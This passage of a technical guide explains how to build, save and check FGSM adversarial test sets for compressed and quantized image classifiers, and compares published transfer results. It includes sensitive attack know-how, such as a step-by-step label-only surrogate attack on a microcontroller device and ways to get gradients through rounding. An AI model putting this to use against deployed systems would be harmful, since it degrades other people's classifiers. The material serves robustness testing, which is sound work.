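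FGSM usually takes only seconds to attack all 10,000 test images. A subset of 1,000 makes sense for slow attacks or for testing on a physical device that handles a few images a second, but it raises the sampling error from about one percentage point either way to about three. If a subset is used, it is worth drawing 100 images from each class, so that always guessing the same class still scores 10%, and saving the images' index numbers.

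Testing several budgets also takes little extra computation, since every budget uses the same gradient signs. It is useful because a single budget may not reveal a difference between models. Many ordinary networks are already near their lowest accuracy at 8/255, so a difference between the original and the compressed version may be visible only at 1/255 or 2/255. Adversarially trained networks may need 8/255 or 16/255 before a difference appears. If accuracy rises again at larger budgets, the step is probably overshooting. Inkawhich tested an MNIST network at seven budgets, and its accuracy fell by 2.4 points between ε = 0 and 0.05 but by 22 points between 0.15 and 0.2. A tester who plans to report a single accuracy figure should choose the budget before seeing the results, and 8/255 is the usual choice for comparison with other work.

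A budget of zero belongs in the sweep as a control. At k = 0, the clean images go through the same scaling, clipping and saving as the attacked ones, so any loss of accuracy on that file must come from the code.

### Errors in the pixel scale

The commonest error is to add 8/255 to an image that the loader has already normalized. For CIFAR-10's red channel, the mean is about 0.491 and the standard deviation about 0.247. The network therefore sees

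u = (x − 0.491) / 0.247,

and a change of 8/255 in u corresponds to a change of 0.247 × 8/255 in x. This is 1.98/255, or about a quarter of the intended budget. The other two channels have similar standard deviations, so the whole attack shrinks by roughly a factor of four. Nothing in the output looks wrong. The program runs, accuracy drops somewhat, and the network appears more robust than it is. On Inkawhich's MNIST network, where ε is a share of the full pixel range, accuracy was 55.8% at ε = 0.2 and 96.3% at ε = 0.05. A fourfold mistake in the budget would have made a serious weakness look like a very small one.

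If the normalization has to stay outside the model, the code must divide the budget by each channel's standard deviation, which gives 0.127 for the red channel at 8/255. The clipping limits must also change, because normalized red values run from about −1.99 to 2.06. Clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 raises every red value below 125 to 125 and lowers every value above 188 to 188. This badly distorts the photograph even without an attack, so the error is visible in the k = 0 file.

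The opposite mistake is to leave the pixels on the 0–255 scale and add 8/255 = 0.031, about a thirtieth of one level. Saving the images as whole numbers then removes the attack.

The same arithmetic gives a rough modern equivalent for the ε of 0.1 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images. That ε was a fifth of those images' standard deviation, or about 12.6 levels on the ordinary 0 to 255 pixel scale. An ε of 0.1 applied after modern normalization, which makes the standard deviation 1, is only about 6.3 levels. The 12.6 figure assumes that the preprocessing only shifted and rescaled each value. If it also whitened the images, a common step at the time that mixes pixels to remove the correlations between them, no ε in 255ths is equivalent, because a uniform limit on changes to the preprocessed values doesn't translate into a uniform limit on changes to the original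 pixels.

The best-known picture from Goodfellow and colleagues shows a panda that the GoogLeNet network labels a gibbon after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. They explain that 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 0.0039, so anyone who copies 0.007 into modern code that uses this scale applies nearly twice the intended change.

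### Clipping and storage

Without clipping, some attacked images have pixel values outside the 0 to 255 range that an image file can hold, which gives the attack an unfair advantage. Saving these images can also corrupt them. Adding 8 to a white value of 255 gives 263, and converting 263 to an unsigned 8-bit integer typically wraps it round to 7, which is nearly black. The saved image then has dark specks in its brightest areas and bright specks in its darkest ones.

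With a whole-number budget such as 8 levels, an 8-bit lossless file holds the attacked image exactly. The original values are whole levels, and they stay whole after adding or subtracting 8 and clipping at 0 and 255. The conversion to integers should still round, because floating-point arithmetic may turn 108 into 107.99999, and code that drops the decimals would store 107.

Other budgets produce fractional pixel levels, which change when the image is saved. Evans and colleagues list ε = 0.01 as their default for FGSM, which is 2.55 levels. A value of 100 becomes 102.55 or 97.45, and rounding gives 103 or 97, so the saved attack has a budget of 3/255, 18% more than stated. Dropping the decimals instead gives 102 or 97, which makes the image slightly darker overall. Attacks with a random start, including PGD, end at fractional levels whatever the budget. If the budget is a whole number of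 levels, rounding can't push them outside it, because the limits are also whole levels.

Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out that a perturbation may fool a model that accepts 32-bit inputs even if it is too small for an 8-bit image to record. Saving the adversarial images as 8-bit files can therefore remove the attack. If the model will receive 8-bit images from a camera, the relevant score is the one measured on the saved images.

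PNG files and plain numerical arrays are both suitable. As uncompressed arrays, the images for the five nonzero budgets take up about 154 MB. Saving only the gradient signs, with one small integer per pixel value, takes a fifth of the space. With the original images, the signs are enough to rebuild the attack exactly at any budget.

JPEG is unsuitable for saving the adversarial images because it can weaken the perturbation. It divides an image into small blocks, converts each block into a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strengths of the fine patterns most heavily. An FGSM perturbation often flips between plus and minus from one pixel to the next, so much of it lies in those fine patterns. When Evans and colleagues applied JPEG after FGSM, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.38% to 45.86%. Their paper elsewhere gives 10.03% for the same network under FGSM alone,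 so the size of the recovery is uncertain, but an increase is consistent with older work that used JPEG as a defence. JPEG can also move some pixel values further from the original than ε allows.

The file format also affects security, because PyTorch's general-purpose save format can contain Python objects that run code when someone opens the file. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical vulnerability of this kind in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) up to version 1.20.1, in which one component loads model weights without the restrictive option `weights_only=True`. Inkawhich sets that option when loading the MNIST network. Sharing the images as PNG files or plain arrays avoids the problem.

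### Checking the files

The first check after reloading is to subtract the original bytes from the attacked ones, using a signed number format so that negative differences are kept. In the k = 8 file, nearly every difference should be +8 or −8, and none should be larger in magnitude. Smaller differences should occur only where the attacked value is 0 or 255. A difference of zero anywhere else means that the gradient for that pixel value was exactly zero.

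The k = 0 file should match the original test images byte for byte, and the model should reach its known clean accuracy on it. The model's score on each attacked file should match the score computed before saving, except perhaps for an image or two near a decision boundary. Users of an attack library can also run one clean batch through both the library's version of the model and their own code, then compare the logits. Foolbox's documentation suggests this check when the two give different results for an image, and it lists mismatched preprocessing and randomness in the model as possible causes.

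Random noise is a useful control. If every pixel value moves up or down by 8 levels at random, accuracy should drop much less than under FGSM. If the two drops are about equal, either the code has a bug or the network's gradients carry little information about the loss.

| Fault | Effect | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Budget added after normalization | Pixels move about 2 levels instead of 8 | Largest difference in the k = 8 file is about 2 |
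| Normalization in both loader and model | Network receives distorted inputs | Poor accuracy at k = 0 |
| Batch normalization in training mode | Logits depend on the rest of the batch | Accuracy changes with batch size or image order |
| Missing clipping | Values leave the valid range | Differences of about 248 after saving |
| Zero gradients | Pixels stay as they were | Zero differences away from 0 and 255 |
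| Minus sign in an untargeted attack | Step lowers the loss | Accuracy rises at small budgets |
| Sign function left out | Changes are far smaller than one level | Attacked file is almost identical to the original |
| Labels out of step with images | Gradient is for the wrong class | Accuracy near 10% at k = 0 |
| Decimals dropped instead of rounded | Some values end one level too low | Differences of +7 and −9 in the k = 8 file |

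Images whose whole gradient is zero should be counted separately, because the attack leaves them unchanged. If the model classified such an image correctly before, the image counts as having withstood the attack. A handful of these images makes little difference, but if there are hundreds, the accuracy figure partly reflects how often the attack failed to change the image. Accuracy that hardly changes as the perturbation size rises from 1/255 to 16/255 is also a sign of this problem.

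Two correct runs can produce different files. Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits of the result, so Kim recommends a PyTorch setting that forces deterministic behaviour. The sign function magnifies these differences. If a gradient entry is 0.000000001 in one run and −0.000000001 in the next, the pixel value rises by 8 levels in one file and falls by 8 in the other. This rarely affects accuracy much, because such pixels have little influence on the loss, but it is a good reason to share the files as well as the code.

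### FGSM in the attack libraries

FGSM takes about ten lines to write by hand, but one reason to use a library is so that other people can repeat the test. Papernot and colleagues wrote when presenting CleverHans that a good score may come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack, and that a standard implementation removes some of that doubt.

The Torchattacks, Foolbox and ART libraries seem to agree on plain FGSM. Kim compared them on the first 50 CIFAR-10 test images with three networks, and all three libraries gave the same accuracies, 34% for an ordinary network and 48% and 62% for two adversarially trained ones. With only 50 images, each image counts for two percentage points, so the test could have missed small differences. It also used library versions from around 2021. But FGSM is so simple to calculate that disagreements between libraries are more likely to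 come from their settings than from the calculation itself.

| Library | Function | How it reads the budget | Clipping | Settings to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | FGSM | On a 0–1 scale, 8/255 by default | Always to 0–1 | Normalization must be in the model |
| Foolbox 3 | LinfFastGradientAttack, also named FGSM | One value or a list, given when the attack runs | To the bounds set for the model | Random start, off by default |
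| ART | FastGradientMethod | eps, in the units of the input | To the range set for the model | Norm, random starts, "minimal" option |
| MindArmour | FastGradientMethod | As a share of the data range, 0.07 by default | To the stated bounds, 0–1 by default | Norm, which is L2 by default |

Foolbox requires the user to state the pixel bounds when wrapping a model and accepts the normalization as a separate argument. Its ResNet-18 example passes the means and standard deviations this way, with bounds of 0 and 1 and the network in evaluation mode. Foolbox's short attack names are easy to confuse, because FGSM is the L∞ attack and FGM is the L2 attack.

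ART's function can run several attacks. Snyk's *art.attacks.fast_gradient.FastGradientMethod*, which shows an older version of the code, lists arguments for the norm, the number of random starts and a "minimal" mode. In minimal mode, the function searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, in steps of a chosen size up to a maximum. The perturbation size can then differ between images, so the output is not a test set at 8/255.

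The last row of the table comes from MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method*. MindArmour is a security library for the MindSpore framework, and its function has the same name as ART's. A user who moves a script from ART to MindArmour without setting the norm gets the L2 attack by default, which is far weaker at the same nominal ε.

The Foolbox version matters when reading older results. Foolbox 2 also had an attack called FGSM, but according to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, it tried a series of step sizes up to a maximum. Accuracy under that attack can be lower than under a single step of 8/255, because the attack makes several attempts on each image.

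Of these libraries, ART appears to be the best maintained. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest, and OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* records a code change in December 2025. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, so scripts for those frameworks need an older release. Foolbox still works as a reference, but Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* counted no commits in the year before its last check, and the newest PyTorch version its developers list for testing is 1.10.1. Before using it with a current PyTorch, it is safer to compare a few of its images with those from a hand-written FGSM.

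In the CleverHans technical report, which is often cited for the method, Papernot and colleagues give the update as x + ε · ∇ₓJ. The missing sign function is presumably a misprint, since the surrounding text calls the method the fast gradient sign method. Code that follows the formula literally would multiply ε by the raw gradient. With ε = 8/255 and a gradient entry of 0.01, the pixel would move by 0.08 of a level, which would be lost in an 8-bit file. The report also describes clipping as optional, so CleverHans results don't necessarily come from clipped images.

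### What to record with the set

Papernot and colleagues ask CleverHans users to report the library version, the attack and all its parameters, and enough about the preprocessing and the model to allow comparison. They also planned to raise the library's major version number whenever a bug fix changed benchmark results, so that readers could tell which scores were comparable.

The results of Evans and colleagues show how an imprecise budget can cause confusion. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, their main results list an accuracy of 10.03% under FGSM at ε = 0.03, but their sweep over budgets lists the same 10.03% at ε = 0.06, and their text gives 23.4% at 0.03. The distortion helps to resolve the conflict. They report it as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the average squared change in decibels and falls as the change grows. If no value moves by more than ε, the ratio is at least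 −20 log₁₀ ε, which is 30.46 for ε = 0.03 and 24.44 for ε = 0.06. The main results list a ratio of 30.22, which is too low for a budget of exactly 0.03 and much higher than an FGSM step of 0.06 would normally produce. It fits a budget of 8/255, for which the minimum is 30.07 and clipping raises the ratio slightly. The 10.03% therefore probably belongs to a budget of 8/255 that the paper rounded to 0.03. Recording the budget in whole levels would have avoided this ambiguity.

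A text file next to the images can hold everything that a later user needs:

- the source images (CIFAR-10 test set, original order, or the index numbers of a subset) and their true labels
- the model that supplied the gradients, with its architecture, number format, clean accuracy and a checksum of its weights file
- the normalization means and standard deviations, and whether they sit in the model or in the loader
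- the attack: untargeted FGSM, true labels, cross-entropy on logits, no random start
- the budget in levels and the pixel range, for example "8 levels on a 0–255 scale"
- clipping, rounding and file format
- versions of the attack library and the deep learning framework, the hardware, the batch size and any determinism settings
- for each image, whether the source model classified it correctly before and after the attack
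- the largest difference found in each file, the number of images with an all-zero gradient, and the accuracy before saving and after reloading
- a checksum of every image file

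## Choosing which model the attack is computed on

FGSM computes each adversarial image from one model's gradient, and another model may still classify that image correctly. A comparison between an original network and its compressed version therefore depends on which one supplied the gradient. Testers use four main designs, and each measures something different.

### Four designs

With a fixed set, the tester computes the images once on the full-precision model and tests every version on them. This simulates an attacker who downloads a public network, computes adversarial images on it and tries them on a product that contains a compressed version. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) calls this the most natural scenario for someone who knows the architecture but not how the device implements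 it.

To make a fresh set of adversarial images for each version, the tester runs a white-box attack using that version's own gradient. This simulates an attacker who has extracted the weights from the device. For a quantized model, the tester needs a simulated copy that lets gradients through the rounding steps.

A reverse set is computed on the compressed model and tested on the original. It shows whether attackers could use a cheap product containing the compressed model to fool the full network. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an intelligence agency that buys a consumer security camera and learns from it how to defeat government equipment derived from the same network.

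A surrogate set simulates an attacker who can feed images to a device but see only the predicted labels. The attacker trains a network to imitate the device and computes the attack on that network.

| Design | Question | Access needed | Cost for 10,000 images | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Do attacks on the original also fool the compressed versions? | Weights of the original, labels from the other versions | 10,000 gradients in total | Poor transfer looks like robustness |
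| Fresh sets | How easily can someone with the weights fool each version? | Weights and usable gradients of every version | 10,000 gradients per version | An uninformative gradient looks like robustness |
| Reverse set | Do attacks on the compressed version also fool the original? | Weights and usable gradients of the compressed version, labels from the original | 10,000 gradients per compressed version | A weak set makes the original look safe |
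| Surrogate set | What can someone do who sees only labels? | Labels from the device, suitable images | Tens of thousands of queries, one training run, 10,000 gradients | A poor surrogate makes the device look safe |

A tester who has all the weights should usually treat the fresh sets as the main result, because each is computed on the version it tests. The fixed set saves little time but is still worth running as a second test. If images computed on the original model fool the compressed model more often than images computed on the compressed model, something is wrong with the compressed model's gradient.

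### Why a fixed set favours compressed models

The linear approximation behind FGSM also predicts what happens when a set moves to another model. Let s be the input gradient of the model that supplied the images and t the input gradient of the model under test. FGSM moves pixel value i by ε · sign(sᵢ), so the tested model's loss changes by about

ε(t₁ · sign(s₁) + … + tₙ · sign(sₙ)).

Each pixel value where the two signs agree adds ε|tᵢ| to the loss, and each one where they disagree subtracts ε|tᵢ|. Let a be the share of the total |t₁| + … + |tₙ| that comes from pixel values with matching signs. The loss rises by (2a − 1) times as much as under a fresh attack. The borrowed images therefore have half the effect when a is 0.75 and, much like random noise, no effect when a is 0.5.

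The value of a is 1 for the model that supplied the gradient and at most 1 for any other model. The attack is therefore always at full strength against the original and weaker against the other versions, whether or not they are harder to fool.

This can hide damage caused by compression. In the first section's rounding example, compression cut the smallest successful change from about 10/255 to about 7/255 (the new margin of 1.4 divided by a gradient sum of 50). Suppose 90% of that sum comes from pixel values where the original's gradient has the same sign. The original's images then act on the compressed model as if the sum were 40, and the change needed is 1.4/40 = 0.035, or about 9/255. At 8/255, a fresh attack would succeed but the fixed set would fail, so the tester would miss that compression had made the image easier to attack.

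Bernhard and colleagues published results that show the size of this bias on CIFAR-10. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network in full precision and again with different kinds of quantization-aware training, then ran FGSM at ε = 0.03, just under 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of their networks.

| Images computed on | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations |
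|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89 | 88 | 79 |
| Full precision | 12 | 38 | 58 |
| 1-bit weights | 33 | 11 | 61 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 82 | 82 | 66 |

Whichever network the adversarial images are computed on, the other network looks about three times as accurate. The network with 1-bit weights scores 38% against the full-precision network's 12% on images computed on the full-precision network, but 11% against 33% on images computed on the 1-bit network. Neither comparison alone shows which network is harder to fool. When each network is tested on images computed on itself, their accuracies differ by one point.

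The same thing happened with 2, 3 and 4 bits for both weights and activations. These networks scored 40–41% on the fixed set, 28 or 29 points better than the original. Under fresh attacks they scored 17–19%, only 5 to 7 points better, so most of the apparent advantage came from the fixed set transferring poorly to these networks.

The network with 1-bit weights and activations behaved differently, correctly classifying 66% of its own attacked images but only 58% of those computed on the full-precision network. Under the linear approximation, images computed on another model can't do more damage than a model's own, so this network's gradient must have been a poor guide to its loss. The full-precision network correctly classified 82% of the images computed on the 1-bit network, but this is weak evidence of robustness because those images came from the same poor gradient and didn't work well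 on the 1-bit network either.

Quantization isn't the only thing that separates these networks, because Bernhard and colleagues trained each one separately. Two training runs of the same architecture produce different weights even when neither involves compression. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured how much this matters. They trained several full-precision copies of the same network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, attacked one copy with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255, and calculated

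transfer rate = images that also fool the second copy / images that fool the first copy.

They used only test images that both copies classified correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy wouldn't affect the result. With SGD, a common training method, the rate was 90% for ResNet-18, 83% for VGG11 with batch normalization and 59% for VGG11 without it. With Adam, another training method, the rates were 98%, 49% and 52%. So if 40% of the attack images fail on a compressed VGG11, differences between training runs alone might explain the failures.

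A tester can check for this by training a second full-precision copy and testing it on the same fixed set. If the compressed model scores no better than the copy, the result is no evidence that compression helped. This control is most useful for distilled networks and networks trained with quantization from the start, because their weights don't come from the original. Ravikumar and colleagues also found that attacks transfer much worse between different architectures. A fixed set is therefore likely to exaggerate robustness more for a distilled network with a different architecture than for a network made by just rounding the original's weights.

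The basic iterative method can produce a stronger fixed set of adversarial images than FGSM. Bernhard and colleagues found that their network with 4-bit weights and activations had 26% accuracy on images from the basic iterative method and 40% on FGSM images from the same source model.

### Transfer between original, pruned and quantized networks

At the SysML conference in 2019, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published one of the first systematic studies of transfer under compression. They tested fixed, fresh and reverse sets on two networks: CifarNet, which has 1.3 million weights and 85.93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the smaller LeNet5, which reaches 99.36% on MNIST. For pruning, they removed individual weights with a method that lets a weight return if it becomes important again during fine-tuning. For quantization, they stored both weights and activations as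 fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits before and after the binary point. They fine-tuned every compressed CifarNet for 300 passes through the data, so their results don't cover rounding without fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues used three attacks, none of which was one-step FGSM. One repeated the FGSM step 12 times with a step size of 0.02, or about 5/255. Another repeated a step proportional to the gradient itself. The third, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest decision boundary. It is unclear how far the repeated FGSM attack could change an image in total. The paper says each image was kept within 0.02 of the previous step, which would allow a total change of up to 0.24, or 61/255, but the notation in its algorithm suggests a limit of 0.02 from the original image. Zhao and colleagues were interested in how the results changed with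 compression, not in the absolute accuracies, which shouldn't be compared with results at 8/255.

Attacks continued to transfer in both directions after moderate pruning. The pruned network's accuracy on adversarial images computed on the original model rose slightly as weights were removed. It peaked near what Zhao and colleagues call the preferred density, the smallest share of weights that keeps the original's clean accuracy, and then fell quickly with further pruning, as clean accuracy did. Testing with a fixed set of images computed on the original therefore makes a pruned network look best at about the density an engineer would choose for other reasons.

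Images computed on extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the original. This matters little in practice, because those networks had lost much of their clean accuracy and few people would use them. Zhao and colleagues conclude the opposite, that attacks from heavily pruned models work effectively against the original. An anonymous earlier draft of *To Compress or Not to Compress* contains the same sentence along with results that support it, so the sentence is probably a leftover and the published results section is more reliable.

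For quantized networks, the attacks worked about equally well at all widths above 8 bits. At 4 bits, they were somewhat less effective in all three designs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller number of bits before the binary point. Their number format had one such bit at a width of 4, two at 8 and four at all other widths, so the 4-bit network had to clip large weights and activations to a low maximum. Clipping removes the information about which of these weights was most important in the original, so an attack computed on the 4-bit network can't use it. This explanation is plausible, but the 4-bit format left only three bits for the fraction, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of clipping and coarser rounding. The explanation may also apply less to current 8-bit schemes, which usually fit the range of values to each layer and clip very little.

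Even without compression, differences between training runs can stop DeepFool's images from transferring. When Zhao and colleagues trained two uncompressed copies of each network from different starts, 60% of the images transferred between the CifarNets and only 7% between the LeNet5s. They deliberately chose attacks that transfer poorly, to find a lower bound. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so a slight difference between models can be enough to make its images fail. FGSM always uses the whole perturbation budget, so it is less sensitive to such differences.

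More recent evidence suggests that 8-bit rounding hardly affects transfer when the compressed model starts from the original's weights. In their 2026 study of networks that decode brain signals, Rehman and Shafique ran fixed, fresh and reverse sets side by side and summarized the results as transfer efficiency:

TE = (clean accuracy − accuracy on borrowed images) / (clean accuracy − accuracy on own images)

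All three accuracies are those of the tested model. A value of 1 means that the borrowed attack does as much damage as a fresh one. Rehman and Shafique used PGD with 20 steps and five random starts. For the EEGNet network, they found the following:

| Compressed version | Accuracy on own images | TE, original to compressed | TE, compressed to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, post-training quantization | 22.6% | 0.994 | 0.997 |
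| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 22.5% | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Half the weights pruned | 23.6% | 0.963 | 0.928 |

The original scored 22.8% on its own images, so the two versions scored almost the same under fresh attacks. Pruning changed which inputs fool the network without making it noticeably harder to fool. The pruned network would score about 25% on the fixed set, so the bias here is only about one percentage point. In a second network, pruning lowered transfer efficiency to about 0.9 in both directions.

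Rehman and Shafique also compared the signs of the gradients. After 8-bit post-training quantization, 98.6% of EEGNet's gradient signs matched the original's, against 86.1% after pruning. If all gradient entries were the same size, 86.1% agreement would leave a one-step attack with 72% of its strength. The measured transfer efficiency was much higher, probably in part because signs flip most easily where the gradient is small and matters least. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 72% describes a single step and transfer efficiency measures the effect of PGD on accuracy, but the gap is still a reason not to judge transfer by the raw share of matching signs.

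The same formula gives a transfer efficiency of about 0.68 for the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks that Bernhard and colleagues attacked with FGSM. The lower bit-widths and the separate training runs could both have contributed to the difference. For their network with 1-bit weights and activations, the formula gives 1.6, and a value well above 1 suggests that the fresh attack failed. The ratio becomes meaningless when a model has little accuracy to lose. After 70% of its weights were pruned, EEGNet had a clean accuracy of 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, so the formula divides by a drop of only two points.

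It is unclear how general the 8-bit result is. It comes from small networks that process signals rather than photographs, and *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) found that transfer from floating-point networks to 16-bit and 8-bit ones depended heavily on the attack and the model. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) covers a wider range of bit-widths on CIFAR-10, but with adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image by any amount. Against networks with a defence called PBAT, the patches succeeded 51.4% of the time at 32 bits, 46.7% at 8 bits and 39.7% at 2 bits. FGSM can change each pixel only slightly, so its success rate may not show the same gradual decline.

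### When the device returns only labels

Huckelberry and colleagues tested a surrogate attack on the small ResNet that MLPerf Tiny uses for CIFAR-10, in 8-bit and floating-point versions. They assumed an attacker who has the device for a limited time, can send images in place of the camera's and can read the predicted label from the output pins. The attacker sees no probabilities and knows neither the weights nor the architecture. The attack had four steps:

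1. Send 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to the device and record the label it returns for each.
2. Take a ResNet-50 or MobileNetV1 that somebody has already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tune it on those labels for ten passes.
3. Compute FGSM or PGD images on this surrogate for 1,000 test images, with a budget of 8/255.
4. Send the attacked images to the device and count the correct labels.

Huckelberry and colleagues estimated from the measured speed of three microcontroller boards that the 50,000 queries would take half an hour to 3.4 hours. After that, new adversarial images need no further queries. The Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs the model's confidence scores, would take 9 to 136 hours, depending on the board and the variant.

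The surrogates agreed with the 8-bit network on 82.7% of images (ResNet-50) and 83.8% (MobileNetV1). The 8-bit network was right on 84.3% of images, and the surrogates on 83.0% and 84.4%. Networks that are right this often must agree on most images, so much of the agreement may come from both having learned to classify CIFAR-10 rather than from the surrogates copying the 8-bit network. A useful control would be to train the same surrogate on the dataset's true labels, with no queries. If its adversarial images transferred equally well, the attacker wouldn't have needed to query the device.

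The attack on the two versions gave these accuracies:

| | 8-bit | Floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| FGSM | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| PGD | 38.0% | 40.2% |

Huckelberry and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. FGSM lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 35.3 points and the floating-point network's by 33.7, a difference of 16 images in 1,000, well within sampling error. In their other task, detecting whether a person is in the picture, FGSM lowered accuracy slightly more for the 8-bit network than for the floating-point one (12.7 points against 11.0), and PGD lowered it slightly less (10.4 against 12.1). They attribute these small differences to randomness in the attack and write that the CIFAR-10 images "transfer equally well" to both versions.

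The method also gives little reason to expect a hardware-specific effect. The surrogate is an ordinary floating-point network, and it learns only from labels, which are nearly the same for both versions. None of the four steps exploits 8-bit arithmetic.

The claim rests instead on how the surrogate attack ranks against others, whose results Huckelberry and colleagues took from *David and Goliath*. The L∞ version of the Square Attack cut accuracy by 82.2 points on the floating-point network but by only 5.2 on the 8-bit one. The surrogate attack had nearly the same effect on both networks, but it looks weak on the floating-point one and strong on the 8-bit one because attacks that rely on confidence scores did much worse on the 8-bit network. Two other attacks that use only labels, Boundary and GeoDA, cut accuracy by 74 to 81 points on both versions, so the 8-bit network wasn't hard to fool.

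Even the ranking is uncertain, because the attacks had different budgets. The surrogate attack changed each pixel value by up to 0.03, or about 8 levels out of 255. On the 8-bit network, the table lists a largest change of 0.01 (about 3 levels) for the L∞ Square Attack, 0.08 (about 20) for Boundary and GeoDA, and 0.22 (about 56) for the L2 Square Attack. The networks used for the other attacks also had clean accuracy 2 to 4 points higher. A fair ranking would require running all the attacks on the same network at 8/255.

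The results support the conclusion that hiding the weights and probabilities of an 8-bit model offered little protection. Someone with a few hours' access to the device could lower its accuracy from 85% to 50% with FGSM, and to 38% with PGD. A white-box attack might well lower it further, but Huckelberry and colleagues didn't run one, so we can't tell how much the surrogate's imperfections weakened the attack.

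A developer can repeat this test by sending the queries to the compressed model on a workstation, where 50,000 predictions take seconds or minutes. The surrogate is most useful when the model runs only in closed vendor software that gives no access to gradients. It can also help when a fresh attack on a quantized model does suspiciously little damage, since the surrogate's gradients don't pass through rounding.

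## Why quantized networks can look more robust than they are

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Bernhard and colleagues found a case of this in a network with 1-bit weights and activations, which was fooled more often by adversarial images made using another network than by images computed with its own gradient. Quantization can cause masking because rounding can block the gradient inside the network, and oversized logits can make it vanish at the loss function.

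### Rounding has a derivative of zero

A quantized activation can only take values on a grid. If the grid has steps of 0.1, every activation between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.4. Raising an activation from 0.37 to 0.38 has no effect on later layers, so the derivative there is zero. At 0.45 the output jumps to 0.5, and the derivative doesn't exist there. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, so a single layer of rounded activations can make the gradient zero for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. FGSM then returns the image unchanged, and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy.

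Rounded weights don't cause this problem. The weights stay fixed during an attack, so a weight quantized to 0.1220 or −1 is a constant that multiplies the signal. A network with quantized weights and floating-point activations therefore has an ordinary input gradient.

The usual remedy for rounded activations is the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as the identity when computing gradients. The network still rounds 0.37 to 0.4 on the forward pass, but the backward pass uses a derivative of 1 for that step instead of 0. Suppose the loss rises by 5 for each unit of the rounded activation. The estimator then passes back a slope of 5, which is wrong for very small changes because they leave the rounded value at 0.4. But if the attack raises the activation from 0.37 to 0.57, the rounded value goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and the loss rises by about 1, as a slope of 5 predicts. The estimate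 is therefore good when an attack moves activations across several grid steps, as it easily can with 8 bits, but much cruder with 1-bit activations, which jump straight from −1 to 1.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described the straight-through estimator as a special case of a more general attack technique. The attacker uses the real network in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces any step that has no useful derivative with a similar smooth function. Making the replacement in both passes was many times less effective against one of the defences they attacked, and didn't work at all against another. A tester should therefore keep the rounding in the forward pass. They also found that attacks using approximate gradients often need more iterations, because each step is slightly wrong. FGSM takes only one step, so its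 errors can't average out.

The straight-through estimator needs a model that the software can differentiate, such as one with simulated quantization, which rounds each value to the grid but stores the result as a floating-point number. Frameworks such as PyTorch can compute gradients through everything except the rounding, where the estimator supplies a substitute gradient. Quantization-aware training works the same way. An integer-only model on a device multiplies 8-bit integers, adds the products in wider integers and rescales the sums. Its software normally contains only the forward pass, and deep learning frameworks don't define gradients for integers, so gradients are unavailable even for layers without rounding. The tester has to use the simulated copy or rebuild it from the stored integers and their scales.

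Huckelberry and colleagues write that the lack of exact gradients has effectively ruled out white-box attacks in security tests of quantized networks on very small hardware. This is true for someone who has only the device, but the developer usually has a simulated copy, which can closely match the device's behavior. When Rehman and Shafique compared simulated 8-bit networks with the same networks on an embedded NVIDIA board, accuracy under PGD differed by 0.19 percentage points for EEGNet and 0.54 for ShallowConvNet. The board's software could fall back on 32-bit arithmetic, and did so for one of EEGNet's convolutions, so this wasn't a test of a fully integer model.

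### Large logits saturate softmax

The other failure happens at the very end of the network. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is p_y − 1 for the correct class y and p_k for any other class k. The input gradient is therefore

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇ₓz_k.

The first term lowers the correct class's logit and the others raise its rivals' logits. All of them shrink towards zero as the network becomes more certain. If a ten-class network puts the correct logit ahead of each of the nine others by a margin m, then

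1 − p_y = 9e^(−m) / (1 + 9e^(−m)).

1 − p_y is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ at a margin of 10 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ at a margin of 40. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so at a margin of 40 the computer stores p_y as exactly 1 and 1 − p_y becomes zero. The same would happen in double precision. The first term vanishes once the margin reaches about 20 in single precision, or about 10.5 in 16-bit half precision.

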